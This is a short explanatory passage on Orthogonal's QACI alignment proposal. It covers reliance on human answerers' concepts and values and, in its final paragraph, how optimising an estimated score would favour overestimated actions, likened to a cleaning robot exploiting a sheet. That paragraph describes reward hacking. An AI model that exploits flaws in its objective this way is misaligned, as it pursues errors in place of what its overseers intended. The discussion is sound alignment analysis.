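Orthogonal must also explain why the result would be good. One commenter objected that their own moral judgments rely on recognising fuzzy features, which no simple formula could capture. QACI partly avoids this objection because the people who answer can use all their ordinary concepts. QACI therefore depends on those people's concepts and values, and Orthogonal accepts that this lets them decide what the AI pursues.

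Finally, no real AI could compute a sum over possible universes, so it would have to estimate each action's score. It would probably need a learned model of the world and of the people answering to do this. If the model overestimated some actions' scores, a search for the highest score would tend to find those actions, just as the cleaning robot finds the sheet.
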